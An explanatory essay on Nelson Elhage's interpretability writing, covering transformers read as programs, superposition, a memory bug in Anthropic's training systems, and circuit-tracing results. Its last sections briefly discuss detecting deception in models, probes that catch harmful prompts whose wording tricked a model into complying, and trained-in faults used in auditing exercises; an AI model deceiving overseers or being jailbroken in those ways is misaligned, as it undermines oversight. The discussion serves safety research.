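# Nelson Elhage's online writing on interpretability and the significance of AI

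## Why a software engineer moved into interpretability

Nelson Elhage is a software engineer and researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He worked on operating systems, computer security and developer tools before moving into artificial intelligence, and joined Anthropic's interpretability team around spring 2021. Since then he has written for other programmers about how language models work internally and about the engineering of training them.

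### Career and writings

Elhage's first full-time job was at Ksplice, a start-up founded by five of his university friends. Ksplice sold security updates for the Linux kernel, the core program of the operating system. Its software changed the kernel's code in memory while the machine kept running, so nobody had to reboot. Oracle bought the company, and Elhage stayed for another year. In late 2012 he joined Stripe, an online payments firm that then had around 30 employees, and stayed until about 2019. He discussed each of these jobs with Beyang Liu, a co-founder of the code-search company Sourcegraph, in *Disassembling and building developer tools, with Nelson Elhage*, a conversation Sourcegraph published on 4 January 2022.

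At Stripe, Elhage helped build Sorbet, a type checker for the Ruby programming language. A type checker examines code before it runs and reports where one part would pass the wrong kind of data to another. In an April 2020 interview with StaffEng, he recalled that a team of three had extended type checking to most of Stripe's code in two years, changing the daily work of about six hundred engineers. At Anthropic, he first worked on reverse-engineering language models. According to his website, he is now on the pretraining team, which works on the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

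Most of what Elhage publishes has nothing to do with AI. On his main blog, *Made of Bugs*, he presents himself as a software engineer with wide-ranging interests, and his list of favourite posts runs from terminal handling to the Apollo space programme. He also has a newsletter, a site for debugging stories and another for programs that become needlessly slow as their input grows. He explains why he likes AI work, and what he thinks it consists of, mainly in the conversation with Liu and in four blog posts: one on his general approach to computers, one on transformers, one on a fault in Anthropic's training systems and one on finding duplicate documents.

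### What interpretability studies

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large collection of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed when the network is used. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A network combines each input with its weights through long chains of simple arithmetic. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change from one input to the next.

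A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Most current language models are transformers, which have a stack of layers that each update a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in the text. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Anyone who holds the weights can look at every one of these numbers and still not know what procedure they together implement. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained network's weights and activations to work out which algorithms it carries out. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Neel Nanda, described the field's question as how good people are at "understanding the internal computation of advanced machine learning models". Security engineers know a related problem from binaries, compiled programs that a machine can run but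 that lack the readable source code. Elhage drew that comparison in *Transformers for software engineers* in April 2022.

### The belief that computers can be understood

Elhage brought to interpretability a conviction about ordinary software. In *Computers can be understood*, he wrote that practically every question he might have about a computer "has a comprehensible answer", and that he can find it if he explores and studies with enough determination. He conceded that no single person understands all the layers of a modern web application, from the transistors up to the code in the browser, but he held that one person can understand every layer to some level of abstraction, and any particular layer as deeply as the purpose requires. He was arguing against the habit of treating the systems one depends on as black boxes.

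He gave several reasons for this. Computers rest on mostly deterministic foundations, meaning that the same state and input lead to the same result, and each layer of software behaves in a mostly reproducible way in terms of the layer beneath. "There is no magic," he wrote. Programmers have also published the source code of many layers, and Intel provides thousands of pages on how its processors behave. Where source and documentation both fall short, an engineer can experiment and inspect. Elhage's example was Google's security group Project Zero, which reverse-engineered the part of an Intel processor that guesses which way a program will branch. He did not think he could have done it nearly as efficiently himself, but he concluded that such work is possible and that often somebody else has already done it and published the result.

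Another reason is less obvious but matters more for neural networks. Elhage believes that computer systems tend to be systematic. Their core logic is much smaller than the full list of their behaviours, and it produces those behaviours or at least organises them. He found this with bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. After years of memorising when to put quotation marks around something, he read about the order in which bash expands a command line. He still had trivia to learn, arguably more than before, but he now had a framework that made it easier to remember and helped with cases he had never seen.

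A programmer who understands a deterministic system well enough can sometimes explain a bug after seeing it once. For example, if a field is unexpectedly empty, the programmer may know that only three places in the code ever set it, and that only two of those could have received an empty value. Engineers on Oracle's Solaris operating system told Elhage that they aimed to find the cause of every kernel crash from a single crash report, and he found that goal inspiring.

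He admitted that the attitude had sometimes misled him. The belief that one can understand a system easily becomes a need to understand it. He once wanted to set up a single web address backed by Amazon's Lambda service, and he was confident that copying a tutorial would have taken about half an hour. Instead, he insisted on understanding each component first, and gave up with 30 tabs of documentation, a server that returned an error whatever he tried, and no clearer idea of what was going on. At other times he spent days isolating a bug in a library whose maintainers had already fixed it in a newer version. He also granted that inferring from a few observations gets harder as a system becomes more complex and less deterministic, so engineers working on large distributed systems need far more data to explain what they see. He therefore qualified his final claim, saying that people can answer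 any question they care to ask "in principle and usually even in practice".

None of this was about neural networks, and only some of the grounds apply to them. Determinism mostly does, because once training has fixed the weights, a transformer's predictions follow from its input by arithmetic, and a researcher can record every step. Researchers can't rely on documentation, because no programmer chose the individual weights or wrote down what they were for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described generative AI systems as opaque in a way that "fundamentally differs from traditional software". Researchers can still experiment and inspect, and hope to find a small core logic. There is reason to expect one in software because the people who design a system have to keep it in their heads, but training has no such constraint. Researchers therefore have to test the hypothesis that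 a neural network has a compact logic people can understand, and success with kernels and databases is weak evidence for it.

### What Elhage gave as his reasons

Liu suggested that Elhage's interest in developer tools had carried over into his new job, which could be seen as better debugging for machine learning models. Elhage said he had not quite thought of it that way, but he agreed in part. Many people at Anthropic shared his belief in fast, pleasant tools and good visualisations, though they applied it more to research. He also saw a different link, his "obsessive desire to actually understand the computer systems that I'm working with". He is unhappy copying and pasting something that works unless he has a decent model of how the pieces fit together, ideally down to the hardware, and he pointed Liu to his blog post on the subject.

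According to Elhage, most people who work with large machine learning models are glad when a model works and do not ask how. He said his colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, took it almost as an axiom that models behave in intelligible ways. When they could not understand something, they regarded that as "a bug in our understanding" and looked for the mathematics or software to fix it. He said this fitted his own wish for systems that make sense.

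He also had a practical argument for it. A team can improve a model by adjusting its hyperparameters, the settings that govern its size and training, and seeing whether the result is better. If the team instead digs until it finds something that makes sense, and the digging works, it ends up understanding what it has built, and in Elhage's view it is much more likely to have learned something that applies elsewhere. But digging may fail, and a team that adjusts settings by trial and error may have a better model in the meantime, much as copying the tutorial would have worked better than his own approach to Lambda.

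Evidence that neural networks can be understood also influenced Elhage. With ninety seconds left, Liu jokingly asked whether he could explain what neural networks are doing. Elhage answered that his co-worker Chris Olah and Olah's collaborators could do so for vision models, with open questions and not in every detail, but "to a way better degree than I realized". He said their published work on networks that recognise images had really changed his perspective on how much people can know about such models. He called it an open question whether the research agenda would keep producing results, or where it would lead.

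Elhage was already doing the work when he gave these reasons why it suited him. He did not tell Liu how he first came into contact with Anthropic, or whether he knew Olah's work before he applied. He also discussed his path into AI for about two minutes in an August 2022 podcast, *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (Kurenkov, 2022), before the conversation turned to the research he and his colleague Olsson were doing on transformers.

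Other parts of his life fit the move, though they may not have caused it. He told Liu that throughout his career he has gone deep into a field until he understood it fairly well, and then found it more interesting to learn something new than to remain an expert. He was explaining why he no longer followed computer security closely, and did not apply the pattern to AI. Security work had also trained him to look beneath the official description of a system. At Ksplice he began hunting for flaws in the Linux kernel as a hobby, and he found one in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The flaw let a program inside a virtual machine break out and run code on the host computer. He has said that his background in software and reverse-engineering shapes how he thinks about transformers, but this describes his method and doesn't explain why he made the move.

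Concern about the dangers of AI may also have motivated Elhage, but the interview does not establish whether it did. In describing Anthropic's research, he told Liu that the company was asking how to build models that are safe, understandable and responsive to the goals of the people operating them. When he spoke for himself, he spoke about understanding. His motive for later moving to pretraining is also unclear, because he lists the move on his website without giving a reason.

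### Machine learning research as engineering

Elhage has been more explicit about why an AI laboratory would want someone like him. At the end of his April 2022 post on transformers, he invited readers to apply to Anthropic and added that strong software and systems engineers needed no experience of machine learning. He wrote that the company tended to be "bottlenecked on engineering" at least as much as on knowledge of machine learning, and that it was happy to teach engineers the machine learning they needed. This was part of a recruitment pitch, given without figures, and it reflects one employee's view after about a year. Still, he was in a position to know, and he was himself an example of the hiring policy he described.

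Talking to Liu about Stripe, Elhage said that in his experience people given a faster tool spend the same time with it and ask it twice as many questions, or begin to use it interactively instead of running it over a coffee break. The speed gives them a new ability, which the usual count of minutes saved leaves out. He was talking about programmers, but if researchers respond in the same way, engineering could limit research, because the quality of their tools would affect which experiments they think of trying.

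His post on duplicate documents shows the kind of machine learning knowledge that an engineer may lack and can pick up. Anyone who collects text from the web gets many near-copies of the same page. Elhage, in *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash*, explained a common way to find them, which OpenAI had used in preparing the training data for GPT-3. One first turns each document into a set of features, for instance the words in it, and defines the similarity of two sets A and B as the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union:

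J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair of documents takes far too long. MinHash instead uses a hash function to assign each feature an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The feature with the smallest number across both documents is a random draw from the union of their feature sets. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when that feature belongs to both sets, which happens with probability J(A, B). OpenAI used ten hash functions and, on Elhage's reading, counted two documents as duplicates when all ten minima matched. The probability of this is J to the tenth power, which is about one half at a similarity of 0.93 and about one in a hundred at 0.63. The filtering shrank OpenAI's data by 10% on average. Before he worked in AI, Elhage thought he knew the common algorithmic tricks, but he had never come across this one.

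Knowledge can also flow the other way. Training a large model takes many machines, and the software that connects them is complicated and in places little used, so its users run into faults that nobody has seen before. In *A Cursed Bug*, Elhage describes one such fault at Anthropic. In the company's largest training jobs, training processes on less than 1% of the machines failed when they tried to start another program. Sometimes the programming language Python reported a "bad address", and sometimes the new process crashed. When the team examined the memory of the failed processes, they found individual pages missing. A page is the smallest block of memory that the hardware manages separately, here 4 kilobytes. The program was using a reasonable address, and the pages next to the missing one were in place.

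How a page can vanish depends on how Linux starts a program. A process first makes a near-identical copy of itself, including its memory, in a step called fork. The copy, called the child, then discards everything and loads the new program. The failures all happened in the brief interval between these two steps.

The trouble came from remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The network hardware uses physical addresses, so a page that receives these writes has to stay at the same physical address. When a process forks, parent and child at first share the same physical pages, and whichever writes to a page first gets a new copy of it. If the parent writes first, it could end up reading the new page while remote data keeps arriving in the old one. To prevent this, the library that manages remote access had the kernel leave such pages out of the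 child. Normally that does no harm, because the child is about to discard its memory.

In this case an Amazon plugin, which let Nvidia's communication software use Amazon's network, had registered a region of only 4 bytes inside an ordinary block of memory. The kernel can only exclude whole pages. The library rounded the 4 bytes up to a whole page instead of rejecting the request, so everything else on that page disappeared from the child process too. The child usually needed none of it. Occasionally the page held the records a process uses to track its own memory, and the child crashed. Other times it held text that Python was about to use, and Python reported the bad address.

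The team caught a process in the broken state, read its memory map and found a region exactly one page long with a flag that meant "do not copy on fork". They already had a workaround. Python can start programs by another method that copies no memory, but only under conditions that hardly any Python program meets. The engineers found no documentation of this and learned it from Python's source code. They changed their own code to meet the conditions, and training ran stably again several days before anyone had identified the cause. Amazon's staff then traced the 4-byte registration and corrected the plugin. Anthropic's own start-up scripts had switched on the page-hiding behaviour, through a setting that somebody had presumably pasted in on old advice. This must have irked Elhage, who dislikes copying what he does not understand. Because of that setting, even a newer Linux kernel that no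 longer needed the precaution would not have protected them.

Finding this fault required knowledge of kernels, memory and Python's internals, but not of how a language model learns. That supports Elhage's remark about the bottleneck better than the recruitment pitch does, though it is only one case. He called the episode "a vindication of a sorts" for his conviction that computers can be understood, and the qualification is fair. The team had tolerated the failures for months and retried when they occurred. They could investigate only because an unrelated update made every training process start other programs early on, which made the rare fault frequent. Elhage thought it basically inevitable that engineers of large distributed systems will leave some of their strange bugs unexplained. The team also traced the fault to a request for 4 bytes that one programmer had written and another could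 correct, whereas the model those machines were training contained no such line of code.

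## Reading a transformer as a program

In his April 2022 post *Transformers for software engineers*, Elhage explained a GPT-style transformer in Rust, a programming language with strict types. He prioritized readability over speed in the code, and took the model's sizes from GPT-3 to give readers concrete numbers.

### The comparison with a binary

Elhage compares studying a model to reverse engineering a binary. In both cases, a person can follow every step but lacks the names and the algorithms. The raw numbers don't show that one stretch of memory holds a customer's address, or that a certain loop sorts a list. Elhage wanted descriptions at that level that would also help people predict what a model will do. Researchers can use those predictions to tell a correct description from one that merely sounds right.

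*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had already drawn the comparison, and the post puts much of that paper's mathematics into code. In June 2022 Olah set out the correspondence term by term in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, and credited conversations with Elhage and others. The weights correspond to the program's binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory, and the features to the program's variables. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations.

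In Olah's mapping, Elhage's Rust code describes only the processor, which was already understood because people designed it and published the design. The program that researchers want to decipher is in the weights, which the code doesn't include. Elhage thought of it slightly differently, with the layers as the instructions of a "very unusual machine" and the weights as the operands, the values that the instructions work on. In both versions, the post explains which operations a transformer has available, but not what GPT-3 does with them.

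### The parts of the sketch

The central data type in the code is called `State`. It is a vector of 12,288 numbers, and the model keeps one for each token position. Interpretability researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Elhage treats `State` as an opaque data structure, meaning that the rest of the program may not look at the individual numbers and has to go through two operations:

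- A query takes the dot product of the state with another vector: it multiplies the two number by number and adds up the results. The answer is a single number, which is large when the state points strongly in the direction of the query vector.
- An update adds another vector to the state.

A layer can't overwrite information and can remove it only by adding its negative. The 2021 paper reported hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Elhage made the type opaque because the individual coordinates should have no meaning of their own. Rotating every state, and changing all the weights that read or write states to match, would leave every dot product and the model's predictions the same.

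The embedding turns each token into a starting state by looking it up in a table with one row for each of 50,000 tokens. Papers often write this lookup as a matrix multiplication, which gives the same result. The states then pass through 96 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a layer of neurons.

An attention layer has 96 heads, and each head has four matrices. Three of them each reduce a state from 12,288 numbers to 128, producing a query, a key and a value. (This query is a vector, different from the query operation on `State`.) To process one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys of that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and the fourth matrix expands the resulting 128 numbers into an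 update for the full state.

Programmers write small functions called accessors to read the fields of a structure that other code may not touch directly, and setters to change them. Elhage described the first three matrices as accessors and the fourth as a setter. Between reading and writing, the head works on 128 numbers, about 1% of the width of the state, so it can move only a small part of what a position holds.

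In the code, the attention functions take a list of states, while the functions for neurons take one state. A programmer can therefore tell from the type signatures alone that only attention moves information between positions. Elhage, who had worked on a type checker at Stripe, wrote that he loves it when types make such a property obvious.

Each block also has 49,152 neurons. A neuron makes one query of the state and applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the function's output and adds the product to the state. Elhage called the operation of a single neuron "almost trivial in its simplicity" and attributed the layer's complexity to the combined effect of all its neurons. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, which account for roughly 116 billion of its 175 billion weights.

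At the end, the unembedding makes one query for each of the 50,000 entries in the vocabulary, and each query produces a score. Softmax turns the scores at the last position into probabilities for the next token. The model computes each score independently and combines them only in the softmax.

The heads account for another 58 billion weights and the two vocabulary tables for a little over 1 billion. The parts in Elhage's sketch therefore contain nearly all of GPT-3's weights, even though he left several things out.

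### How a state can hold more features than dimensions

Elhage suspected that transformers store far more than 12,288 features in a state. They could do this by giving features directions that are almost, rather than exactly, at right angles to each other. A space has only as many directions exactly at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number that are almost at right angles. Researchers call this way of storing features superposition.

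Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±1/√d, which is ±0.009 for d = 12,288. Among a million random directions, the largest dot product with a given direction would be only about 0.05.

Suppose a state contains one feature at strength 1 and a hundred others at the same strength, all in random directions. A query for the first feature returns 1 plus a hundred errors of about 0.009 each. The errors have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.09 (0.009 times the square root of 100). A neuron can filter out an error of that size by responding only above a threshold. With a thousand other features present, the error grows to about 0.3, and with twelve thousand it is as large as the signal. Because the error depends on how many features are present at once, the model can represent many more features as long as most are absent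 from any given token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. A network trained to store five features in two dimensions kept two and dropped the rest if all five were usually present, but arranged all five as a pentagon if each was absent 90% of the time.

Space in a transformer's state is limited. Halfway through GPT-3, more than two million neurons have added their output to a state with 12,288 numbers. The unembedding is crowded too, with 50,000 query vectors in 12,288 dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured how much the unembedding's query vectors overlap in four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as the random-direction estimate predicts. They treated each token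 as a feature, so the measurement supports superposition in the unembedding but doesn't show how the layers before it store more abstract properties.

Superposition means that features are not stored at individual memory addresses. To find a feature, someone reading the model has to find its query vector, and the weights do not include a list of these vectors.

Elhage later found that the opaque type was slightly less opaque than he had assumed. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million weights and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached values far above the rest, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. The researchers then trained models that applied fixed random rotations whenever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. These models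 performed as well as the original, so a transformer does not need special coordinates.

They suspected Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training, because it scales the adjustment for each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this suspicion. In its experiment on a model with 12 million weights, the special coordinates disappeared when a simpler training algorithm replaced Adam. Elhage's abstraction therefore correctly describes what a transformer can compute, but training can create structure that one wouldn't expect from the architecture. Reverse engineers see the same thing in binaries, which contain traces of the compiler that produced them.

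### Attention as two functions

At the end of the post, Elhage rewrote the attention head without queries, keys or values. For a state x at the current position and a state y at an earlier one, the score is the dot product of W_Q x and W_K y. This equals

xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

so the two matrices affect the score only through their product. The value and output matrices likewise act only through the product W_O W_V. In the new version a head has two functions. The first, called QK, takes two states and returns a score, which settles where the head copies from. The second, called OV, takes one state and returns an update, which settles what it copies.

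Different versions of the four original matrices can produce the same result. For example, one could scramble the 128 numbers in the queries, undo the scrambling in the keys, and get the same scores. The 57th number in a query vector may therefore have no meaning of its own. The merged functions remove this ambiguity. They also show that where a head copies from is separate from what it copies, so researchers can study the two one at a time.

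In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues applied the QK form to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote each state as a sum of features. Because QK is linear in each of its two inputs, the score splits into a sum with one term for every pair of features, one from each position. They gave the model a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and breaks off at a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The important heads gave the earlier "Sally" a high score partly because that token carried a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature only in those heads' score calculations, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The method explains the score for one position at a time, but it does not automatically explain why the softmax gives one position more attention than the others. *Decomposing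 Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, instead splits the space of queries and keys into a few small parts that people can interpret.

### The cost of the readable form

Elhage wrote that nobody would run the merged version, and he worked out why by counting multiplications for one head. Let n be the number of tokens, d_model the width of the state (12,288) and d_head the width of the head (128). In the usual form, the head applies four matrices of size d_head × d_model at each position, which takes 4·d_head·d_model·n multiplications. Then for each of the n² pairs of positions it needs d_head multiplications for the score and another d_head to weight the value. The total is

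2·d_head·n·(2·d_model + n)

An intermediate line in the post leaves out a factor of n, but the final formula is correct. For GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 14 billion.

The merged version applies the large matrices again for every pair of positions, so the sum in the brackets becomes a product:

2·d_head·n·(2·d_model·n)

That is about 26 trillion multiplications, roughly 1,900 times as many as in the usual form. Programmers normally move slow calculations out of an inner loop, and Elhage deliberately moved them back in. Most of the increase comes from this repetition, not from the merging itself. A program that computed each position's part of QK and OV once and stored it would still work with vectors of 12,288 numbers, but it would need about 116 billion multiplications, roughly eight times as many as the usual form.

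Elhage also used the formula to point out that the term for the n² pairs, which is why people call attention quadratic, "contributes very little" in large models because d_model is generally much greater than n. For GPT-3 it was 8% of the multiplications in a head. The remark has become less accurate because the context of commercial models has grown much faster than their width. In a head of GPT-3's dimensions, the two terms are equal at 24,576 tokens, and the quadratic term would make up 89% of the work at 200,000 tokens, a length that several commercial models accept. Its share of a whole block, including the neurons, would rise from about 3% at GPT-3's context length to 73% at 200,000 tokens.

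Counting multiplications also leaves out memory traffic, which matters when a model generates text one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights and the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, modelled this for DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the commercial chips they considered, memory traffic limited performance for every form of attention they compared.

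DeepSeek's design makes the merged form practical. For each token, the model stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which it could reconstruct the keys and values of all 128 heads. If it merges the query and key matrices, it can compute scores directly from the compressed vectors without reconstructing the keys. Each head's merged matrix is small enough to be useful, with 1,536 × 512 entries compared with 12,288 × 12,288 in Elhage's version. Geens and Verhelst estimate that recomputing the merged matrix at each step is fastest on most hardware. Elhage was right about the implementation he wrote down, but the readable form and the efficient form can be closer than his example suggests.

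### What the programming view leaves out

DeepSeek can merge only part of its queries and keys because the rest carry information about position, one of three things Elhage said he had left out of his sketch. Without positional information, a head in the first layer would compute the same update if someone shuffled the earlier tokens. The original transformer added sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to the states. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which divides a vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. *CommVQ* (2025) describes this rotation being applied to queries and keys in open models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen; the post mistakenly says keys and values. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

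The rotation sits between the two matrices in the QK function, so they can no longer be multiplied into a single fixed matrix, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. DeepSeek therefore uses a separate set of queries and keys for position and merges the matrices for the rest. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) extends this division to other models. In Elhage's code, QK would need the distance between the tokens as a third argument.

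The other two omissions matter less. Layer normalisation rescales the state before a layer reads it, which keeps training stable. Elhage thought one could usually ignore it when reasoning about the model, though strictly speaking it makes the answer to each query depend on the size of the whole state. Biases are constants that a network adds after some multiplications, and a model without them can get the same effect by keeping one coordinate fixed at 1. GPT-3 also has a feature that Elhage did not list. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, some of its layers restrict attention to nearby tokens, which makes the quadratic term smaller still.

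The programming view itself creates a larger gap. In the Rust code, two neurons in different layers appear unrelated. One adds to an opaque state, and the other queries it many lines later. But because updates are sums and queries are dot products, the dot product of the first neuron's output vector with the second neuron's query vector gives the strength of the direct connection between them. The 2021 paper called such connections "virtual weights". Multiplying two matrices gives all the virtual weights between a pair of layers, a step that is much less obvious when the neurons are written as a list of objects. These weights cover only the direct route, since the layers in between may also read the first neuron's output and respond to it nonlinearly.

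Elhage wrote that treating the weights as matrices exposes "a lot of rich structure" that the computational view cannot easily express, and that he got the most from switching between the two views. The Aunt Sally example needs both. The code shows that only attention could have carried "Sally" forward to the end of the text. But because it shows each head reading and writing on its own, it does not show that the heads depended on earlier ones. Kamath and colleagues found that an earlier set of heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to the token after it, which marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt for the later heads to find.

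## How far a neural network can be understood

In his April 2022 post on transformers, Elhage wrote that the interpretability team wanted to understand how models implement their capabilities. He said the team ideally hoped to "articulate and describe in detail the algorithms that are being executed" inside a model, in terms that help people predict its behaviour. He called this an aspiration and gave no date or probability of success.

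### What the aim assumes

Elhage did not argue step by step that the aim is achievable. A reconstruction of the argument needs four premises:

- A trained network carries out definite computations.
- Researchers can observe all of them.
- The computations divide into parts that a person can grasp.
- Descriptions of those parts predict what the network will do on new inputs.

Elhage's comparison of a neural network with a binary gives good reason to think the network's computations are definite and observable, since a person can follow every step in both. The only random step is when a program picks the next token from the model's probabilities, and researchers can record that choice too.

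The comparison to reverse engineering is weaker support for the idea that a network's computations divide into parts people can understand. A reverse engineer knows that a binary once had readable source code, whereas a trained network never had any. In February 2023, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Filan that he would explain the field by starting with the reverse engineering of a compiled binary. By 2025, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he was calling the field the biology of AI, because evolution and training both produce complicated things without any incentive to make them understandable. In an essay on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, Jack Lindsey, Nanda and Tom McGrath also compared models to living organisms, whose mechanisms nobody programmed.

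A sceptic can go further and argue that a large model's behaviour might depend on so many small contributions that an accurate description of it would be about as long as the list of weights.

The best reply is that training has sometimes produced compact algorithms anyway. Nanda trained a small model on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. He studied its weights and found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which nobody had given it. But the network was tiny and its only task has a neat mathematical solution, so the result is weak evidence about how much of a large language model is equally tidy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it a "belief" that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, and adds that the field has no agreed formal definition of such a description.

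Once a reverse engineer knows that a function in a binary sorts lists, they can predict what it will do with a new list, because a programmer wrote it to handle lists in general. A description of part of a neural network may fit every input on which researchers checked it but fail on others, where parts they left out make a difference. Researchers can extend the description whenever it fails, which works as long as it stays short enough for a person to use. Only experiments can settle whether it does.

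### Tracing circuits in Claude

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at a particular next token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because of superposition. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced the neurons with features that are easier to interpret. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of each layer of neurons:

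a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1,ℓ) · a(1) + D(2,ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ,ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the state that layer ℓ reads, a(ℓ) lists how active each of that layer's features is, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of the layer's output. E and D are matrices learned in training, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the imitation and the real output. It also penalises active features, so only around a hundred, out of as many as 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, are active at each token. In the terms of Elhage's Rust code, a feature, like a neuron, makes one query of the state, but it can write an update at its own layer and every later one.

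When the researchers replaced the neurons of an 18-layer model with features, the imitation gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of their test cases, which excluded those that the original got wrong or found very easy. To study a particular prompt, they corrected the imitation by adding back whatever it missed at each point and fixing the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected version always gives the same output as the original on that prompt because the researchers built it to do so, so this agreement is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

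The result is a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. A connection's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the virtual weight between the two features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. They then suppress or add features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph implies.

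Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers set out to show that the model wrote the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. Instead, they found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and the line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed that feature, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. The finding is more convincing because it contradicted what the researchers expected.

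Another case shows that a network can have understandable parts that a programmer would be unlikely to write. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path to estimate the answer and a parallel path to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Anthropic said that even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. The graph shows whatever the features miss as unexplained error. For one disguised request to write malware, almost everything on the disguised words was error, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. The method also fixes the attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show why a head attends to particular tokens. When the model was asked what year the Second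 World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph traced this answer to the token "B" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Work on attention by Kamath and colleagues later that year addressed part of this gap.

The experiments also test something narrower than Elhage's aim. Suppressing "rabbit" shows what a feature does in one couplet the researchers had already traced. To predict behaviour, people need descriptions that hold for text nobody has examined, and each graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read connections that apply to all prompts directly from the weights of their replacement model. This worked for the addition of small numbers, but interference between features often made these connections harder to interpret than the graphs. The graphs were a fair guide within single prompts, where the influence they showed one feature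 having on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when the researchers made the same change to the corrected replacement model and the original model, the differences between the two grew from layer to layer.

### Amodei's optimism and Nanda's change of mind

These results encouraged Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In April 2025 he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he felt "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and compared this to an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027.

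Amodei's goal is easier in one respect than the detailed description of algorithms Elhage had hoped for, since a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without being able to describe everything the body does. Amodei also indicated that a full description was far off. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

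Nanda once shared the larger hope. He told 80,000 Hours that Olah's work on image models had made it seem plausible that people could understand networks fully, or at least get incredibly far. By 2025 he had concluded that "the ambitious vision just hasn't worked out very well". He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

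Nanda's main argument was that researchers could conclude from a model's internals that it is not deceptive only if the part they did not understand was too small to contain deception. He saw no realistic prospect of understanding a model that well, though he did not think any other method could provide such a guarantee either. He favoured work that helps without complete understanding, such as probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that check whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. In one study, his team used probes to detect harmful prompts even when their wording had tricked the model into complying. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team now chose work it could test on current models against concrete safety goals.

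Amodei and Nanda agreed about much of the evidence. Both cited exercises in which one group at Anthropic trained a fault into a model and other groups tried to find it, some using interpretability tools. They disagreed about how far to trust a scan that found no problems. Amodei expected scans to have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, whereas Nanda expected them to provide useful evidence but thought they might still miss something important. Nanda's argument is stronger where safety depends on the absence of a fault, because a method that captures only a fraction of a model's computation can find deception but can't rule it out.

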